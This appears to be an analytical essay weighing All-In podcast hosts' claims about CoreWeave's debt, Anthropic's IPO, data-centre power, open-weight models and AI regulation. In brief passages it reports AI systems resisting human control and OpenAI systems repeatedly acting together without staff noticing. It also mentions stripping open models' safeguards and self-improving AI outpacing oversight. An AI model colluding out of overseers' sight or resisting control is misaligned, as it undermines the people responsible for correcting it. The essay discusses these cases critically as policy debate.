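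Investors became worried in October. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), the yield on bonds that CoreWeave had issued in June at 9.675% rose to about 15%. On the October episode, Palihapitiya instead cited the price of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default. He put it at 953 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $9.53 a year to insure $100 of debt. He read this as a 16% chance of default in any one year and about 55% over five years.

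His figures follow from a standard assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money. A default would then cost the insurer 60 cents on the dollar, and the price would cover expected losses only if the yearly default rate were 0.0953/0.6, or about 0.159. The chance of default within five years is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.159), or about 0.55. (Multiplying 16% by five gives 80%, but that counts companies that have already defaulted as if they could default again.)

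The result depends heavily on the recovery rate, which nobody knows in advance:

| Price of insurance | If lenders recover 20% | If lenders recover 40% | If lenders recover 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 953 basis points (October) | 45% | 55% | 70% |
| 1,314 basis points (25 November) | 56% | 67% | 81% |

Even with the right recovery rate, these figures probably overstate the real odds of default, because insurers charge more than their expected losses to compensate for taking the risk. They charge still more when defaults are likely to come in a general slump, when their other investments are also losing money. If this extra charge made up a third of the October price, the five-year chance of default would be about 41%.

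Calacanis quoted lower odds from Polymarket, a betting site, where traders put the chance of CoreWeave filing for bankruptcy at 15% by the end of 2027 and 23% by the end of 2028. Palihapitiya's method gives about a 17% and 30% chance of default by the same dates. A company can default without filing for bankruptcy, so the two estimates needn't match.

Palihapitiya blamed interest rates. CoreWeave had about $35 billion of debt and needed to borrow about $35 billion more, while its contracts fixed what customers would pay. His team estimated that the company was within about $5 billion of breaking even. If CoreWeave paid 15% on the new debt instead of its average of about 8.5%, it would owe nearly $2.3 billion more in interest each year, which would use up that $5 billion in a little over two years. He also warned that a ten-year Treasury yield of 6% would severely strain every business that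 depends on the gap between borrowing costs and fixed income. The yield reached 5.07% in early December, according to his newsletter *Anthropic's AI Finds a Theoretical Weakness in Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026).

Despite the 55%, he didn't think CoreWeave was in real danger. He called its position a confidence game and expected the trouble to pass within about a month. He also said that CoreWeave itself couldn't go bankrupt, because its debts were in the boxes. That was too strong, since CoreWeave itself has also sold unsecured bonds.

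Sacks preferred to watch the payback period, the time a project takes to recover its cost. CoreWeave reported 2.5 years on contracts that typically last five, and he couldn't see how such companies would lose while payback stayed that short. He said he would get nervous if it lengthened. The payback period is a good test of whether a contract is profitable, though the 2.5 years is CoreWeave's own figure, and a company with profitable contracts can still run out of cash if lenders won't refinance its debt.

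Horowitz had experienced the danger at his company Loudcloud, which needed internet bandwidth in 1999, when it cost $15 a megabit and suppliers insisted on three-year contracts. By 2001 the price had fallen to 50 cents. He thought CoreWeave was better placed because chips were scarce, but the business still frightened him too much to invest.

Palihapitiya's one-month period passed without relief, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record 1,314 basis points on 25 November. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, but interest of $846 million and a net loss of $709 million. Interest equalled about 23% of revenue, and without it the company would have made a small profit.

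CoreWeave then borrowed $4.35 billion without much trouble. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported orders of more than $10 billion in *认购订单超100亿美元！* (2026). The price of insurance on CoreWeave's debt fell by more than two percentage points that week, though it was still over twice June's level. Ehsan (2026) explains in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* that the loan was expected to cost about 7%, when an unsecured CoreWeave bond yielded 18%, because a contract with Meta and the chips themselves back the loan. But Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power, according to *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

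Sacks was right that lenders would still finance a good contract. Palihapitiya was right that they had become wary of the company holding it.

### Palihapitiya's advice to Anthropic

Palihapitiya's worry about financing also shaped his advice to Anthropic, which was planning to go public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. He told the company to accept a valuation of $1 trillion and raise about $250 billion at once, to secure computing power for the next three to five years. Its adjusted operating profit was roughly $1.8 billion a quarter, a margin of 11%, which wouldn't pay for much construction. Horowitz had no doubts about demand for the shares. He said OpenAI and Anthropic threatened almost anything else an investor might own, which is a reason to own shares in both.

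Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, which implies about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Anthropic raised about a third of what Palihapitiya had recommended and sold about 5% of the company. His plan would have meant selling 20–25%, depending on whether his $1 trillion valuation included the new money.

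So far his price looks too low. A $1 trillion valuation works out at about $55 a share. The stock dipped below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). However, selling three times as many shares would probably have held the price down. He also recommended the extra cash as protection against several bad years, so his advice can't be judged on two good weeks.

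### Electricity and the opposition to data centres

By October, Palihapitiya thought the lasting advantage in AI would be electricity. A startup with a brilliant product might find that a cloud company had no capacity left, so he expected land, power and data-centre buildings to become extremely valuable. This shortage is a more serious obstacle to Calacanis's startups than JP Morgan is, because it also affects unregulated software companies.

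In the translation, he forecasts an American shortfall of about 1.4 terawatt-hours by 2050. A single one-gigawatt data centre uses that much in two months, so either he or the translator must have got the figure wrong. The broader claim doesn't depend on the number. Data centres need power, and Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) put the five biggest cloud companies' capital spending at more than $750 billion for the year, up 67%.

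Friedberg had said almost the reverse in April. He thought much of AI would run on phones and home computers, and that data centres wouldn't have "much to do with the benefits". If he is right, a large supply of electricity is a much weaker advantage. But cheaper AI encourages people to use more of it. If each answer needed a thousandth of the electricity, total demand would fall only if the number of answers grew less than a thousandfold.

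The hosts and their guests have mostly treated local opposition as a mistake. In May, Sacks said data centres and power plants were creating hundreds of thousands of construction jobs, and told Calacanis not to turn "this boom off". Gurley blamed Anthropic's warnings about AI for some of the opposition. Friedberg also disliked calls to stop data centres, but his reason weakens Sacks's case, because the public would lose little from blocking data centres if they hardly matter.

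Sacks's point about jobs also leaves out the effect on electricity bills. Large data centres need new transmission lines and generators, and the legal-policy site Lawfare notes that all of a utility's customers often share the cost. Residents can therefore reasonably object that they could pay more for electricity without getting a job or a cheaper service in return.

In August, investors told Axios that the opposition was largely a matter of education and would mostly fade after the November elections, according to *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026). The opposition had not faded by election day, when Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or slow construction. *AI: The Blue Wave & AI Data Centers* (Parekh, 2026) cites an estimate that those states have more than 40% of planned American capacity. In an exit poll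 quoted in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), 56% of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote.

The new governors can do little about the data centers due in 2027. Just before the vote, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) estimated in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that builders had already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts of capacity due that year in the 20 leading states. They expected another 62.2 gigawatts nationally in 2028, but builders had not yet started on most of it. If states block part of the 2028 capacity, sites that already have permits and power will be worth more, as Palihapitiya predicted. The opposition that he and his co-hosts regret would then protect the companies that built first.

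Friedberg's hopes are longer-term. He told *Modern Wisdom* that progress in AI, robotics and energy would bring down the cost of living, and that energy would become cheaper than ever. Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, is the most ambitious route to cheaper energy. Its fuel would cost very little, but customers would still have to pay for the reactors and power lines, and new reactors are unlikely to arrive in time for the data centres due in 2028. If cheap power did become plentiful, the advantage that Palihapitiya considers lasting would be temporary.

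## Open models, risk and regulation

On the All-In episode of 29 May 2026, Calacanis said that China's Communist Party was leading the open-source movement in AI. Palihapitiya corrected him: "They're leading the open weight movement. It's not open source." Anyone can download and run either kind of model, but a strictly open-source one also comes with its code and training details.

The difference affects the hosts' arguments. A company that wants to keep its data private needs only the weights, because it can then run the model on its own computers. A researcher who wants to know what the model learned from, or whether its developer planted a flaw in it, would also want the training data.

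### Keeping data away from the labs

Calacanis calls his version of the case for open models "intelligence sovereignty", a phrase he says he coined in February 2026. It means stopping somebody else's AI from analysing your photos and notes and telling you "how to interpret the world". He sees this as going further than privacy, which stops other people from seeing those files. He thinks Apple could benefit, since its computers can run fairly large models at home or in an office.

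The business version of this argument came up on 3 July, after Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir announced a system that would let US government agencies own the hardware, the data and the model's weights. In StationLM's transcript, *AI Sovereignty Wars, Palantir-Nvidia Deal, SCOTUS Birthright Ruling, Newsom's CA Budget Lie* (2026), Sacks argued that a company that shares its trade secrets with a frontier lab may be training a future competitor. His main example was the design-software company Figma. Anthropic's chief product officer sat on Figma's board until three days before Anthropic launched a rival product, Claude Design. Sacks also said Anthropic built Claude Code after seeing how well Cursor, one of its biggest customers, was doing with a coding assistant.

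These cases are good evidence that a lab will compete with its own customers, but not that Anthropic used customers' data to do it, since anyone could see that Cursor was selling well. An open model would have kept Figma's secrets from Anthropic, but Figma would still have had a new competitor.

Palihapitiya was also interested in the cost. 8090 had tested several set-ups on a common corporate job, moving old code to a newer framework. Claude with 8090's software around it was 1.4 times cheaper than Claude alone. An open model with the same software was 16.4 times cheaper, though three times slower. If the software saves the same proportion with either model, switching to the open model made the job about 12 times cheaper (16.4 divided by 1.4).

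That is a big saving, but the company that sells the software measured it on a single task. Palihapitiya also ran the test through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models on other companies' servers. A business that wanted the privacy Sacks described would have to rent or buy its own hardware, and the test didn't measure that cost.

### The predicted ban

In May, Sacks predicted that the push for AI safety rules would lead to an attempt to ban open models. He noticed that when Anthropic wrote about threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, it kept mentioning that users can remove an open model's guardrails. He thought the company was putting "predicate facts in the public record" to justify a ban later. He said a ban couldn't reach files on people's laptops, but cloud companies would stop hosting open models. American businesses would then find the models much harder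 to use, while the rest of the world carried on using them. Palihapitiya said other countries would then "leap frog us".

The argument became more urgent in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a blind test of front-end programming (building the parts of a website that users see). 卜 reports in *硅谷知名风投家警告* ("Prominent Silicon Valley investor warns", 27 July 2026) that some people in the United States responded by calling for limits on open models. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not Anthropic, signed a letter against restricting open models too early.

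Palihapitiya said on that weekend's podcast that American shares would crash if the government intervened. He argued that a company like Coca-Cola would have to pay 50 to 100 times as much for AI as the best alternative would cost, while its foreign competitors would not. Its profits would fall, he said, and investors would mark down its shares.

The mechanism is plausible but the numbers look too high. His own test earlier that month had found a factor of 16 at most. Suppose a company spends 0.1% of its revenue on open models. A hundredfold increase would take that to 10%, which is more than many companies make in profit, but a 16-fold increase would take it to only 1.6%. Costs would also rise only for work that open models do now. A company that already uses Claude for everything would see no immediate change, though Anthropic might raise its prices once its cheapest competitors had gone.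 So a ban could well hurt American companies without crashing the stock market.

By August, Sacks expected the ban on open models to take the form of safety standards. According to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), an automatic summary of the 21 August episode, he predicted that regulators would apply the same standards to open and closed models and call it fairness. No open model could meet standards that required its developer to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model. This makes his prediction harder to test, because he could count almost any strict safety standard as a ban.

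### Models that nobody can recall

The main objection to open models is that a developer can't take one back after release, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. A lab that runs a closed model on its own servers can still fix it, block a user or switch it off.

Sacks came close to conceding that an open model can't be recalled once it is released when he asked what banning one could mean. "It's a file, it's a bunch of numbers," he said. If a government can't collect all the copies, a developer who later discovers a problem can't either.

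He answers that concentrated power is the greater danger, and that people are safer when many companies and individuals have capable models. Having many models to choose from protects customers from a lab that overcharges or spies on them, because they can leave, but it does less to protect people from someone who uses a model to harm them. If somebody used an open model to help design a pathogen, the victims would gain little from having their own models unless AI helped defenders at least as much as attackers. It might do so in cybersecurity, because a company can use AI to find and repair its weaknesses before attackers find them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in July that open models strengthen security. Defending against a pathogen is harder, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even after scientists have designed it.

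Palihapitiya responded in August that openness itself helps with safety. According to Shortform, he said outsiders can check an open model's behaviour by reading its "thinking tokens", the text it generates while working through a problem. That could help researchers catch a model that behaves badly by accident, but it wouldn't stop a user who had removed the safeguards to make it behave badly. Reading a model's reasoning also doesn't strictly require open weights, since a closed lab could publish it.

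The hosts' argument about other countries is stronger. An American ban wouldn't stop a foreign attacker from downloading Kimi K3, and it would mostly burden law-abiding American companies. Restrictions would do more good if they applied before release and China agreed to similar ones.

### The Pope's encyclical and concentrated power

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Calacanis introduced it on the podcast as a 235-page warning that technology is never neutral and takes on the character of the people who build, finance and control it. He said some of the Pope's requests were "not very debatable", and mentioned retraining for workers, protection for children and a ban on autonomous weapons. He called the ban "the Skynet rule", after the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. So Calacanis accepts some regulation in principle, though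 he didn't say who should write or enforce it.

Sacks agreed with the Pope that centralised power was the biggest risk, but thought governments were the most likely to abuse it. He said an agency with the power to approve models would keep expanding its definition of safety, as he believes officials did when they pressed social media companies to remove disinformation. He preferred competition, with antitrust law enforced aggressively if one or two companies took over the market.

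Gurley dismissed the encyclical because it was modelled on Leo XIII's of 1891, which had warned about industrialisation. Since then, he said, the working week had fallen from over 60 hours to 34 and American child labour from 18% to zero, while real wages had risen eight- to tenfold. He credited innovation and capitalism, "which is exactly what Leo XIII was warning against". But Leo XIII defended private property and asked for fair wages, shorter hours and the right to form unions. Growth made many of these improvements affordable, but unions and labour laws also helped bring them about, so Gurley's figures are a poor argument against regulating AI.

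### What each host has said about catastrophe

Palihapitiya has said much more about the people who warn of catastrophe than about catastrophe itself. In May he described a political danger. If an algorithm decided who received benefits or pay, he said, a single system giving a single answer would be "incredibly dangerous", and he wanted 100 or even 100,000 versions so that people could challenge the result. A year earlier, while discussing graduate jobs, he had compared language models to autocomplete. Given that context, the remark is only weak evidence that he had little fear of them escaping human control.

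Calacanis takes misuse seriously. He pointed out in May that AI can help people make bioweapons as well as write term papers. He also told a story about a birthday party at which Elon Musk argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether humanity needed protection from AI. The argument began with reports that an experimental system had resisted human control, but Calacanis concluded that AI was too powerful for any one person to own. Concentrated ownership is a different problem from loss of control. An AI that nobody can control is dangerous whoever owns it, and more owners might make it harder to contain.

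Friedberg has the most distinctive view, though it is thinly documented. He missed the May discussion, and the fullest account of what he said on 21 August is Shortform's summary. He argued that governments won't be able to review models stage by stage once recursive self-improvement works, meaning that AI systems can design better versions of themselves without human help. A lab that dislikes its country's rules could move anywhere with chips, electricity and an internet connection. He wanted the United States to avoid rules that would drive labs abroad, because it would lose both their expertise and the chance to oversee them.

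His premise could equally support acting sooner. If oversight stops working once AI can improve itself, governments have to set any rules before then. Moving a frontier lab would also be harder than he implied, because the lab needs huge numbers of scarce chips, and the United States already controls where many of them can go. He may well be right that one country's rules would have limited effect, but that also supports an international agreement. Shortform doesn't record whether he thinks human extinction is a realistic possibility.

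None of the three has given a probability of catastrophe in these discussions, or said what evidence would make him more worried.

### Self-regulation

On 21 August the hosts also discussed who should check AI models. Amodei and other AI leaders had supported a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under government supervision and is funded by them. Sacks said this would effectively be a government agency. He argued that new models would have to queue for approval if it tested them before release, and he thought FINRA itself mainly protected big banks from startups. He wanted labs to coordinate openly through papers, conferences and technical standards, and he wanted carelessness punished under existing liability laws.

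Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) describes another proposal, modelled on the film industry's rating system, for companies to regulate themselves without reporting to the government, but doesn't name the host who suggested it. Shortform lists Musk among FINRA's supporters, while Summify reports that he preferred the film model. Palihapitiya favoured openness over private arrangements between labs. Neither summary makes clear which kind of self-regulation Calacanis or Friedberg thought best.

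Film ratings work partly because the main risk is that a viewer sees something unsuitable, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who never chose to use it. Liability is also a weak safeguard, because courts act after the damage and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. The developer of an open model might also be in another country.

Sacks sensibly prefers published research, but he complained that Anthropic researchers had used more than 200 prompts to get an alarming result in a study of how models behave under pressure. That complaint is somewhat at odds with his preference, because publishing the method so that critics can object to it is the kind of openness he recommends.

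### The regulatory capture argument

The hosts' broader case against Anthropic has four steps:

1. Frontier labs publicise the dangers of AI.
2. Public fear leads governments to make rules.
3. The rules burden small competitors and open models more than they burden the labs.
4. The warnings therefore serve the labs' commercial interests.

The first step is plainly true of Anthropic. The second has some support, but the rules haven't always suited the labs. If Anthropic was trying to frighten the government into helping it, the plan backfired in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after Amazon reported that the model's safeguards could fail. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to StationLM's summary.

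The third step is the strongest. A $10 million safety review would cost Anthropic about 0.015% of its annual revenue, at the rate reported for the third quarter, but it would bankrupt most startups. Palihapitiya added in May that a lab would know far more than the officials supervising it. "If the refs don't understand the game, you'll run over the game," he said. But both problems depend on the rules legislators write, which could exempt small developers and fund regulators with technical expertise.

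Palihapitiya himself has undermined the fourth step. In July he said that if the government banned open models, the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI would collapse, because investors would see that the companies' revenue depended on protection in a single country. If he is right, Anthropic would be foolish to want a ban. It might want one anyway because it has misjudged its own interests, but then the warnings wouldn't serve those interests.

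The hosts also disagree about what Anthropic's leaders believe. Gurley suspected that they sincerely thought they were "midwifing a deity", and Calacanis called this delusions of grandeur. Sacks asked why such people would bother with regulatory capture. Palihapitiya replied that anyone trying to build a "super God" would want to set the rules for competitors, and accepted that the leaders could be both sincere and strategic. That is possible, but if their warnings are sincere, they can't be dismissed as marketing.

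Even if all four steps were correct, they wouldn't show that the dangers are imaginary. On 30 August, for example, Palihapitiya posted a response to an article by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel about AI systems at OpenAI that had repeatedly acted together without staff noticing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used to shut* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he called the article "extremely meticulous" and predicted that people would use it to "shut down open source". He expected them to argue that if a lab can't control its closed models, open ones will be worse. He may have been right about the politics, but he didn't dispute the facts or answer the argument, which is reasonable.

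On 12 September Palihapitiya quoted a sentence by Amodei: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He described this as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). The quoted sentence doesn't mention open source. A slowdown for everyone might preserve Anthropic's lead, but one for only the most advanced models would give open developers time to catch up. To support his reading, Palihapitiya would need to show which kind Amodei wanted.

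Amodei had answered some of this in August in a long reply on X, where he seldom posts. He was responding to the investor Gavin Baker, who said on the podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Fortune, 2026). An earlier Fortune article (2026) describes Amodei rejecting the choice between regulation that concentrates power and the wide distribution of AI, including through open models. He also acknowledged that the industry had a problem with trust.

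Neither man's statement is strong evidence. Baker's story was second-hand, and an executive would probably deny seeking regulatory capture whether or not he was. Amodei's point about the false choice is still fair, because a country could require safety tests for the most powerful models and leave the rest alone.

Jacob Coxon's warning is a better test of the capture argument. He left Anthropic in September when he spoke publicly about the risk of extinction, so he was probably not trying to help the company sell more AI. He could still be wrong, but his critics need to answer what he said about the danger.

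The hosts could answer that sincere people sometimes help businesses with less sincere motives. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", because Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them for profit. Strict AI rules might help Anthropic in the same way.

That possibility is a good reason to check who gains from each proposed rule. But whether Coxon is right depends on what the models can do and how well their developers control them.
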